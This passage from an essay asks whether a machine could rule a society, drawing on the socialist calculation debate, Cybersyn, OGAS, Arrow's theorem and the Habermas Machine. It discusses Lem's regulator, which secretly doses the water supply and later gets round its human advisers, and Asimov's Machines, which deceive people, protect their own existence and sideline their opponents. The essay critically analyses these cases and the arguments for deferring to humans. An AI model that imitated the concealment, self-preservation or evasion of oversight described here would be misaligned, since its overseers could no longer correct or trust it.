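The case also applies to some parts of government more than others. A ruling machine need not plan shirt production. It could set a water tariff and let laundries decide how much water to use, which would use Hayek's mechanism instead of replacing it. But much of what a government has to know has no price. When the tariff doubles, a golf course and a family with a dialysis machine both have a reason to use less water, and their meter readings don't show which of them can do so safely. Mises noticed the same gap. He wrote that a man calculating whether to build a waterworks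 could not include the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil.

### Too much to compute, or too little to compute with

A planner with all the data might still be unable to process them in time, and one with ample computing power might still lack the data. People who argue about computers and planning often answer one of these objections as if it were the other.

Yuri Maltsev, a Soviet economist who had moved to the United States, illustrated the lack of computing power with a joke in his foreword to Mises's essay. The economist Nikolai Fedorenko had joked that even with computers, Soviet planners would need 30,000 years to draw up one complete and balanced annual plan. Arithmetic gives a similar figure. Solving equations for ten million products by the schoolbook method takes on the order of ten million cubed, or 10²¹, operations. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would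 need about 32,000 years.

*Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) defends computer planning, partly on the grounds that planners don't have to solve the equations that way. Most products directly use only a few others. If each of the ten million products has 100 direct inputs, a computer can work out the inputs, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on, with about a billion multiplications per round. A hundred rounds would take the same computer under two minutes. The result is a plan whose quantities are consistent with one another. Finding the best plan is harder, especially where doubling the inputs does not double the output, but a planner could start from a consistent plan and improve it. For ordinary production, the objection from computing power no longer has much force.

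Cockshott and Cottrell respond to the problem of missing data by disputing Hayek's comparison of prices to a telecommunications system. They argue that a price reduces many facts to one number and loses most of them, whereas a computer network could transmit the quantities themselves. Firms already keep much of this information in electronic stock records and design files. This reply works well for the surplus stock in the warehouse but less well for the laundry, because a record of how much water the owner bought at the old price does not show what she would discover at a new one.

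### What AI might change

The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports that some scholars and policymakers now expect AI to overcome the informational limits of planning, while the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses AI's limits. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) makes the most careful case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. It treats the two objections separately, arguing that AI makes local knowledge easier to record and transfer, and also lets a central office process more of what it receives.

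Their model is of a firm with a headquarters and *N* local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Headquarters can process *K* of the cafés at once. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working alone can obtain a share α of the uncoordinated value. Central ownership is certain to produce more than local ownership if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

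The more cafés headquarters can process, the less valuable coordination has to make effort before central ownership is sure to win. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about twelve times as valuable if headquarters can process only ten cafés, but just over 20% more valuable if it can process all 100.

But the formula assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. In another version of the model, managers cannot pass on their knowledge, and a café's ovens are useless without it. Local ownership then always produces more, even if headquarters has unlimited computing power. A manager who owns the ovens has a stronger reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, since she could still profit from knowing them if she fell out with the chain.

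So a lot depends on how much knowledge AI can transfer. In a 2023 column reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu infers from Hayek's remark about statistics that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed information. This inference is too quick, because statistics fail by lumping unlike things together, and a model that reads a plumber's messages and looks at her photographs need not do that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that learn tacit skills from recordings of experts at work, so with enough recordings of valves, a model might learn even what the plumber hears in the valve. They also list what such systems miss, including rare cases with little data and people with unusual tastes, though they expect these gaps to shrink. But a machine still cannot learn from messages nobody has written or experiments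 nobody has run.

Large companies already do some central planning. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating restocking orders for each one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count these among the early signs of centralisation. But Mises argued in 1920 that the branches of a firm can keep sensible accounts because the market around them supplies prices for the goods and labour they use. Walmart plans its stock centrally, but it buys the goods from manufacturers that compete with one another. Its success shows that central planning can work on a very large scale inside a market, but doesn't show that it could replace one.

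AI may also move knowledge away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that a franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its shops do is already in the company manual. With a good enough AI system, a restaurant owner could forecast demand herself and leave the chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of the firm. His argument makes it less likely that central control would be the most efficient use of AI, but it does not rule out one system gathering the knowledge.

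An experiment would help here, but no proper one seems to exist yet. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares algorithms for planning from one centre and from many, though it acknowledges that it does not yet test them on the same discovery problem. Such a test would have to hide some production methods from everyone at the start and let participants use resources to discover them, because giving the planner the correct production figures would assume away Hayek's objection. People's wants would also have to change during the test.

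### Two attempts to build the network

Chile tried a modest version of central coordination while its socialist president, Salvador Allende, was nationalising much of its industry. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British specialist in applying cybernetics to management. Their project, Cybersyn, used a network of telex machines to connect factories with Santiago and a program called Cyberstride to check production figures for unusual changes. The team also planned an economic simulator and an operations room for decision-makers.

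Beer's design left many decisions to the factories. If Cyberstride detected a fall in output, it alerted the factory's own managers first, and they had a set time to fix the problem. The alert went to the next level only if they failed. This was a partial concession to Hayek, because most local knowledge could stay in the factories.

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. The government used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which trucks and roads were available. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes about 2,000 messages a day passing through the network. It helped the government keep supplies moving, but the strike ended only in November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. People typed the messages, read them and decided where to send the trucks. The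 episode is good evidence that fast communication helps a government use local knowledge. Cyberstride's statistics had little to do with the response, so the episode is no evidence that software could have governed.

The team finished a prototype of the operations room around the start of 1973, but no government ever ran an economy from it. The simulator remained experimental, and by May 1973 only about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined the system to any degree. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn how well the complete system would work.

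The Soviet plan was far larger. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a nationwide computer network for managing the economy, later known as OGAS. He planned a main computing centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local access points. Washington was worried enough for the CIA to create a special task force, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*.

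The Soviet Union never built the network, and Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames this mainly on fights between ministries. Whoever ran the network would see everyone else's figures and control a huge budget, so the Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance each tried to keep the other from running it. When the Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970, the general secretary and the prime minister were both absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a more modest plan and praised computers that controlled lights and music in henhouses to make the hens lay more. The Politburo approved a much reduced version. Ministries then built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data.

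OGAS therefore stalled because the people who had the information, or wanted it, did not want someone else to have it, and not because its equations were too hard or because people, like the plumber with her valve, could not explain what they knew. This is a further difficulty for premise 2, because a central system gets many of its facts from people who can gain by distorting them. In the foreword to Mises's essay, Maltsev describes how Soviet planners set an enterprise's permitted profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10%, a factory that spent 200 could book twice the profit of one that spent 100, so a manager had no reason to report that he could do the job for less. A machine could avoid some of this by measuring things directly, as a water meter does. But it would still have to ask people what they need the water for, and they would know that their ration depended on the answer.

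### Lem's black box

In 1964, seven years before Beer heard from Chile, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem criticised Beer's ideas in *Summa Technologiae*, a book of essays on the future of technology. Lem considered whether a regulator could keep a society stable even if nobody, including the regulator, understood how. Neither side of the calculation debate had taken this possibility seriously.

He called such a device a *black box*. Its users can see what goes in and what comes out, but no one knows the rule that connects them. A person can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the mechanics of the jump, and Lem thought engineers might likewise build or grow a system that controls an economy, and learns from its mistakes, without first having a theory of the economy. If Lem is right, a machine could do without much of the knowledge that premise 2 requires, because it would need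 only usable connections between events.

Beer imagined a steel mill that regulated itself like a living organism while a board of owners set general policy. Lem replied that the mill's "brain" would still make moral decisions whenever it laid off workers or cut their pay to keep production efficient. Several such mills might also bankrupt one another. These problems would make it tempting to put a bigger black box in charge of the smaller ones, with instructions to enforce labour law and reduce unemployment. Lem called government by this highest regulator *electrocracy*.

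Suppose, he wrote, that the regulator predicts that population growth will lower the standard of living. It learns of a harmless chemical that reduces fertility and decides to add it to the drinking water. The plan works only if it stays secret, because people who knew about it would drink from wells instead. The regulator's builders can guard against this by making it publish its plans and by giving a human advisory body the power to stop them, and the advisers then stop this one.

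The regulator's next attempt is harder to catch. It finds that births fall where people use a certain medicine against tooth decay, so it promotes the medicine. Neither the regulator nor its advisers know that the medicine causes a genetic mutation. This mutation reduces fertility only when combined with another, which is caused by a popular baldness treatment. The advisers test the medicine on animals and find nothing wrong, because the animals have not had the baldness treatment. The regulator has followed its rules and hidden nothing, but it has still brought about what the advisers had forbidden.

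Lem's biology is contrived, as he half admitted, but the weakness he describes is real. If a machine searching for useful correlations examines a billion pairs of unrelated variables and accepts only correlations that would arise by chance one time in a million, it will still accept about a thousand false ones. Real connections can be just as dangerous if they work through something nobody is measuring. Lem suggested that after a century of rising living standards, people might discover that every sixth child was growing a short tail, or that the population had become less intelligent because clever people are harder to regulate. Noticing such harm may require knowledge that the machine doesn't need to keep the economy stable.

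Lem thought that any complex system can in principle be regulated, and that using a machine to regulate a society would be possible but undesirable. The machine would learn by trial and error on millions of people. If its builders ordered it to preserve a social system that tends towards crises, force might be the only way to keep that system steady. Human beings, unlike the parts of an organism, also want to know how the whole works and not just what they are supposed to do. And because a society's goals change, a regulator built to serve them might later work against the people it regulates. Lem wanted scientists to use black boxes to model societies and study questions too complex for them to solve unaided, while people went on making the decisions.

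## Can a society's aims be stated to a machine?

Lem's regulator at least had orders from its builders. Premise 3 is that a society can give a machine such orders by stating what it wants as a goal definite enough for the machine to pursue. In *I, Robot*, the American writer Isaac Asimov (1950) told a story in which a goal changes after people have stated it.

### The Machines nobody can disobey

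In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, four giant calculating Machines run the world economy, one for each Region of the Earth. Like all Asimov's robots, they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Unemployment and famine have disappeared. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal falls two months behind schedule, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, fears these are the first steps towards a war and consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin.

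The two of them rule out some possible explanations. The manufacturer's research director insists that the Machines correct their own faults, so they cannot have miscalculated. Nobody can have fed them false figures, because a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data. Byerley concludes that executives must be ignoring their instructions. Several of those involved belong to the Society for Humanity, whose members hate taking orders from a Machine, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

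Calvin replies that disobedience makes no difference. The Machines record how far each executive departs from their instructions and allow for it next time. If a manager always produces 10% less than he is told to, a Machine that needs 900 tonnes will order 1,000. Calvin concludes that the errors must be deliberate. Because the Machines work for everyone at once, she reasons, the First Law has become a ban on harming *humanity*. Economic disruption harms humanity, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than the loss of the Machines, so they have to protect themselves first. They are easing their opponents out of influential jobs while hurting each one as little as possible. For example, a factory owner in the Society loses his iodine plant and ends up as an engineer at the competitor that put him out of business.

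Calvin thinks the Machines may also be steering people towards a way of life that nobody has asked for, such as a farming society with a smaller population, or a rigid caste system. In her view, only the Machines know what is best, and they will not tell people because people would resist. She thinks this is wonderful, though Byerley is horrified.

Nobody in the story chose this aim. The builders wrote a rule about individual human beings, and the wider rule follows only if it is acceptable to harm a few people to spare many, which many people would deny. The builders also left "harm" undefined, and by the end of the story it covers hurt pride and possibly industrial civilisation. They left as much open as the council that told its machine to "share the water fairly".

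Nobody can check the aim either. Mathematicians used one artificial brain to design a more complex one, and after ten such steps no human could inspect the result. When Byerley, the official in charge of the inquiry, asked a Machine to account for the surplus steel, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin admits that her theory is a guess based on a lifetime's experience. Prosperity would confirm her theory that the Machines serve humanity, but hardship would not refute it, since the hardship might be part of a good that only they understand. Byerley, who Calvin thinks is a robot himself, could not tell such a Machine from one with a fault or a different aim.

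In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer called Multivac works out what Americans want by questioning one of them. In the story's 2008, this replaces the presidential election, and the "Voter of the Year" is Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, Multivac already has most of the information it needs and only has to check "certain imponderable attitudes of mind". Muller answers questions for three hours and afterwards remembers only one, about the price of eggs.

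If a model of the electorate lacked only one quantity, a well-chosen citizen might supply it, so a statistician could defend the method. But pollsters can check their predictions against election results, and Multivac has no such check because it replaces the election. Even with an exact record of how every American ranked every option, it would still have to turn millions of rankings into one decision.

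### Votes that go round in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the difficulty in 1785. Suppose three councillors have to choose between cutting the factories' water, banning garden watering and raising the price of water.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Factories | Gardens | Price |
| Ben | Gardens | Price | Factories |
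| Cleo | Price | Factories | Gardens |

Ana and Cleo prefer cutting the factories' water to a garden ban. Ana and Ben prefer a garden ban to a higher price. Ben and Cleo prefer a higher price to cutting the factories' water. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although every councillor has a consistent ranking. If the council votes on two options and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy.

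Of the 216 possible combinations of three rankings, 12 produce such a cycle, so if all combinations were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be one in eighteen. With a very large number of voters, the chance is about 9%, and it grows with more options. People's opinions are not random, though, and clear cycles in real elections seem to be rare.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. In the form now usual, his theorem concerns any rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for society, and it sets five conditions:

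- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Its result ranks all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

When there are at least three options and at least two voters, no rule satisfies all five conditions. More computing power does not help, because the theorem applies to any procedure. A machine that ruled by people's rankings would have to give up at least one of the conditions, just as a parliament must.

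It could give up the ban on cycles and toss a coin whenever one arose, but then chance would decide who goes short. It could also give up the first condition and handle only questions on which opinions follow a simple pattern. Suppose the only issue is the daily ration, and Ana wants 60 litres, Ben 80 and Cleo 110. If each prefers rations closer to her or his own figure, 80 litres beats any other proposal, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. But many disputes cannot be arranged along a single scale. The city's choice between factories, gardens and prices is one of them, and a machine could arrange it that way only by ignoring some of what people think.

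Dropping the fourth condition gives power to whoever lists the options. Suppose five residents each award two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three rank the factories first, the gardens second and water from tankers third. The other two rank the gardens first, tankers second and the factories third. The gardens win with seven points, against six for the factories and two for tankers. If somebody removes tankers from the list, a first choice is worth one point and a second none, so the factories win by three to two. Removing tankers changes the winner even though all five residents ranked them below the gardens.

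A machine could also collect more than rankings. Suppose the councillors score each option from 0 to 10.

| | Factories | Gardens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cleo | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The garden ban wins and the cycle disappears. However, the total means something only if Ana's 10 reflects as strong a feeling as Ben's, and nobody knows how to check that. Cleo can also cheat by claiming that cutting the factories' water is worth 10 to her. That option then wins with 20 points, and she avoids the garden ban, her last choice. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives both difficulties as reasons for a machine to combine rankings instead of scores. Rankings do not prevent all cheating, however. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible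 results, every voting rule that does not rely on a dictator or on chance sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her ranking.

The two remaining conditions are the hardest to give up. A machine that always followed one person would be consistent, but it would be that person's tool. Muller is not a dictator in this sense, because Multivac uses his answers to estimate what other people want. A machine that overrode a unanimous preference would be doing what Calvin suspects her machines of doing.

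### Aims without a common scale

Arrow assumed that each person can rank the options, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a reason to doubt this. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that people have many ultimate values, that these can conflict, and that no single measure settles how much of one is worth giving up for another. Philosophers call this view *value pluralism*. Berlin thought that liberty and equality were both real goods, not matters of taste, and that a society which chose more of one could lose some of the other.

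Suppose a city can save either a 200-year-old orchard or the pool where most of its children learn to swim, and a councillor who has thought hard about it finds neither plan better. If she considered them exactly equal, saving one extra tree would make her favour the orchard, but it probably doesn't. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of values that lack a common measure. A machine that gives each option a single score cannot represent it, because unequal scores would make one plan better, and equal scores would let any addition to one plan break the tie.

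The machine could keep separate scores for trees and swimmers and report that neither plan is better on both. Somebody would then have to choose, and the machine would be an adviser. Or the machine could choose for itself, using a trade-off between trees and swimmers that nobody gave it.

Governments already make such exchanges. If a council pays two million for a crash barrier that should save one life but refuses to pay ten million to save another, it has put a rough price on a life. So a machine might still be able to decide if pluralism is true, but its decision would not follow from the values that people had stated, which is what premise 3 requires.

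People can sometimes agree on a formula. In the early 2000s, as Tessler and colleagues recount, the American system for allocating donated kidneys took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant was expected to add. Critics objected that this might be unfair to the elderly and neglect medical urgency. The process of replacing it took 20 years and many rounds of consultation with doctors, patients and others. The new algorithm weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. That is encouraging for a decision that hospitals face in much the same form every day, but the city can't wait that long because its reservoir will be empty in two months.

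The kidney planners at least agreed that the problem was how to distribute kidneys. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that most public problems are less clearly defined than that. They called these problems *wicked*, meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrasted them with *tame* problems such as chess, where the players know what counts as a solution. A wicked problem has no final formulation and no clear end point. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and each attempt changes people's lives in ways that nobody can fully undo.

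The way a wicked problem is explained determines the remedy. A city may be short of water because the rains failed, because the mains leak, because water is too cheap, or because the council let developers build too many houses in a dry valley. All four explanations may be true, but the first points to rationing, the second to spending more on repairs, the third to raising household bills, and the fourth to restricting development. Whoever tells a machine which problem to solve has therefore already made much of the political choice, and if the machine defines the problem for itself, it makes that choice too.

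Rittel and Webber probably defined wicked problems too broadly, since they counted even adjusting a tax rate as one. Some public problems are fairly tame, such as a cholera outbreak that doctors have traced to one well. A machine could also work on wicked problems as good planners do, by reconsidering the problem as it went along, but it would then not be pursuing an aim that the society had stated to it.

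### The monkey's paw

Even if the people of the city did agree on what they want, they might state it badly. Wiener illustrated this danger in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that their son has died in a machine accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy. They use the second wish to bring him back, but when something knocks at the door in the dark, they use the third to send it away.

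In such tales, Wiener observed, magic grants what people ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". He expected automation to be just as literal, especially when the machine learns. A machine that plays a war game for victory will pursue victory even if its own side dies out, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. He worried in particular that the United States and the Soviet Union might be considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used such weapons, so no expert could have defined victory from experience.

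He also explained that badly stated aims had done little damage so far because people had been too weak to carry them out in full. Suppose a city takes its water from a river that carries 100 million litres a day, and the council has always told its engineers to pump as much as they can. The old pumps manage 70 million, so 30 million flow on to the wetlands. The council has never needed to tell the engineers to spare the wetlands. If new pumps can take all 100 million, engineers following the same instruction will dry out the river.

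People normally catch such mistakes along the way by comparing each stage with what they expected and turning back if they do not like the result. Wiener called this *feedback*. People cannot do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wanted a handle in every self-driving car so that a passenger could take over before it hit a tree. He argued that fail-safe devices would not be enough, because engineers can build them only against dangers they have already recognised.

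Today's language models are much less literal than the paw. A chatbot asked for £200 would assume that the parents want their son alive, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean. This weakens Wiener's argument about the wording of requests, but the difficulty remains, because developers train these models to score well on some measure of success, and that measure can also leave out the wetlands.

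### Learning what people want

When an aim is hard to state, a machine might learn it from people instead. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described algorithms for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine observes somebody's behaviour and infers what goal would explain it. The city's machine could study how residents cut back during a water shortage and infer that they stop watering their lawns before they give up showers.

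Russell later argued, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, that a machine which is unsure of people's aims has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose the machine assigns a 70% chance to a plan benefiting the city by 10 and a 30% chance to it harming the city by 10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the machine first asks the water commissioner, and she always knows which plans to cancel, the average rises to 7. If she misjudges a fraction *e* of plans, the average is 7 − 10*e*, so asking her is better if she is wrong less than 30% of the time.

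The machine's chance of being wrong is also 30%. With these payoffs, it has a reason to defer only while it expects the commissioner to make fewer mistakes than it would. That reason weakens as the machine learns. While it lasts, a human can veto the machine's decisions, so this reply to Wiener works best where the machine does not rule.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to what people want. A man who waters his lawn during a drought may love his lawn, may not have heard about the ban, or may have forgotten to turn off the sprinkler. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a machine cannot distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it by observing behaviour alone, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The machine also needs assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and those assumptions are partly about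 how people ought to live.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, proposed a more ambitious target in 2004. Under his *coherent extrapolated volition*, a powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed. In one of his examples, a man who wants a diamond chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he chose would not give him what he wants.

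The proposal has an advantage over a fixed list of aims. A machine given its list in 1700 might still be protecting slavery, while an extrapolation could in principle take account of the arguments that changed people's minds. But it assumes that improved people would agree, and Berlin's pluralism gives a reason to doubt this, since someone who knows everything about liberty and equality may still have to choose between them. Yudkowsky allowed for disagreement by having the AI hold back where wishes conflict, and he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. That might stop a catastrophe that everyone would oppose, but it would not settle how to divide the water between the factories and the gardens.

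The citizens could not check the result either. If the machine predicted that wiser versions of themselves would choose a farming life, they could object only as their present, less wise selves. Like Byerley, they would be relying on somebody's guess that the machine was right.

### A machine that drafts what people can accept

A more modest reply is to let a machine help people find an aim and leave the approval to them. Christian List, James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2013 that organised discussion can bring people's rankings closer to the orderly pattern Black described, especially on less familiar issues. But such discussion takes time, and a human mediator can listen to only a limited number of people.

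Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It was named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to select the leading drafts. The participants then ranked those drafts themselves, criticised the winner, and ranked revised versions.

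The simulated election uses rankings and does not meet Arrow's fourth condition, so the list of drafts can affect which one wins. Nearly identical drafts cannot split the vote, which prevents one common abuse. But apart from excluding exact duplicates, the researchers did nothing to make the drafts represent every view. The first model can therefore influence the result through the drafts it supplies, somewhat as the official did by striking tankers off the list.

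To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for every winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who could not revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

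In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of cases. Groups also moved closer to agreement, which the researchers measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a position (an 80 to 20 split counts as 60 points). The gap widened by about eight points on average, meaning roughly one person in 25 changed sides. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When other groups only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. However, people seemed to converge just as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

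Minorities made up an average of 29% of each divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinion still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The most important result for premise 3 comes from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants spent only about 15 minutes on each question and heard no expert witnesses. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country still rose from 39% before deliberation to 51% afterwards. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that biased statements had caused the shifts. A machine would have found majority support for easier asylum entry only if it had polled the assembly after deliberation. On at least some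 questions, then, people do not have a settled aim that a machine could record.

A statement that a group endorses also falls far short of a goal for a ruler. It may record where members agree and disagree without specifying how many jobs are worth one orchard. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system which seeks endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. This would repeat the monkey's paw problem, because the system could win everyone's endorsement most easily with a statement that says nothing. They add that the system may predict people's rankings less accurately if they write in non-standard English, and that people who learn how it works might misstate their opinions to steer it.

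Their main proposal for larger groups is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. But working in stages can distort the result, because if each stage passed on only the view of six out of ten, a position could win with the support of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating would make such an extreme result very unlikely, and recording dissent in the statements would make it even less likely.

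Critics have questioned whether agreement is the right target, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several of their objections from 2025. Volpe argued that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another. Palomo Hernández argued that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for, which is Rittel and Webber's point applied to the mediator.

 

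The same 2026 paper also reports an objection from Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think that treating disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen relationships among the people deliberating, who can hardly form them if they never meet. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of the field, notes that certain groups are markedly less willing to accept AI mediation.

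*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different bottleneck, people's limited attention. A machine can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A representative would have to predict how a resident would respond to arguments she has never heard, and the asylum figures give some indication of how far a person's answer can move in fifteen minutes. Using representatives would also remove the step in which participants in the 2024 study read the machine's draft, criticised it and caught its mistakes.

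Tessler and colleagues did not intend their system to make binding policy. People can amend or reject the statements it proposes. A city could use it during the drought to find a rationing plan that most residents would accept, and the council would then vote on the plan.

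## Is wise judgment something a machine can have?

If a machine ruled the drought city, no council would vote on its plans, so the city would depend on the machine's judgment. Premise 4 is that this judgment could match that of the best human rulers, even in situations nobody planned for.

Water rationing involves a lot of routine, so a harder decision makes a better test. Suppose a government has almost won a civil war. Four thousand armed rebels are still in the hills, and their commander offers to surrender if the president pardons them all. Some of them burned a village and killed 600 people, and the victims' families want trials. The president has a week to answer.

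Critics who say that no machine should answer for her may mean that it would lack the *ability* to choose well, that it would not *understand* what a burned village or a pardon is, or that it would have nothing *at stake* because the outcome would not matter to it. Premise 4 is a claim about ability. A lack of understanding or stakes counts against the premise only if it makes the machine's decisions worse or means that the machine does not really decide at all.

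### Wisdom about particular cases

The oldest of these arguments comes from Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which explains why general knowledge is not enough for practical wisdom. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, and even someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. People learn such particulars from experience, which takes time, so Aristotle thought the young could be good at geometry but not practically wise. Practical wisdom also requires perceiving what a particular case calls for. The president might know that amnesties often end wars and still fail to see that this commander cannot control his men.

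But Aristotle is hard to cite in support of the view that wisdom and calculation are opposites, because he writes in the same book that deliberating and calculating are the same thing. He also notes that people call even some animals practically wise, because they show foresight about their own lives.

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from *cleverness*, the ability to achieve whatever aim one has. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character, because a wicked person is mistaken about what to aim at. By Aristotle's test, a sculptor who spoils a statue on purpose is better at his art than one who spoils it by accident, but a person who acts badly on purpose is less wise than one who does so by mistake. A machine that would pursue any aim with equal success is therefore only clever. Aligning it with its makers' aims would not make it wise unless those aims were good.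 Aristotle's claim is partly about ability, since wisdom requires judgment trained by experience, and partly about something close to having a stake, since the wise person has to want what is good.

In essays of the 1940s and 1950s, the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott made a claim purely about ability, that every activity involves two kinds of knowledge. People can state technical knowledge as rules, as Falck explains in *Romanticism in Politics*, whereas practical knowledge is tacit, like a plumber's ear for a failing valve. According to a passage quoted in *The Roots of Conservatism*, practical knowledge "exists only in practice", and people can acquire it only by apprenticeship to a master. A cookery book, for instance, is of little use to someone who has never cooked. Oakeshott thought politicians who governed from a book of principles were making the same mistake as a novice who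 relies on a cookery book.

VoegelinView compares him with Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who argued that knowing how to do things comes before knowing facts about them. Ryle's main argument was a regress. Someone who knows a rule must still know when to apply it. If that took a second rule, applying the second would take a third, and the person would never act. At some point, people must be able to apply a rule without consulting another. This shows that nobody could write down all of a skill as rules for a person to consult, but not that only people can have skills, because a computer also carries out its basic operations without consulting further instructions.

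Isaiah Berlin, whose pluralism challenged premise 3, applied a similar idea to statesmen. In *Political Judgement*, a BBC radio talk, Berlin (1957) asked what quality people see in a politician when they call him wise. His answer, in the text later published in The New York Review of Books (Berlin, 1996), is a gift for combining a mass of shifting data that are "too many, too swift, too intermingled" to label one by one. In his example, a driver in a desperate hurry comes to a rickety bridge and cannot stop to calculate whether it will bear his weight. Any engineering he knows will help him only if it has become a half-instinctive skill.

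Berlin's main example was Bismarck, who could guess how Germans, Frenchmen or Russians would react without any conscious inference that historians know of. The Emperor Joseph II of Austria was probably better read than Bismarck but politically inept. Berlin called Bismarck "far from admirable" and wrote that successful statesmen have this gift whether they are wicked or virtuous. Aristotle would have called a wicked one merely clever. The disagreement affects how much premise 4 demands. A machine has to match Bismarck's feel for how people will react, and if the best rulers must be good as well as effective, it also needs better aims than his.

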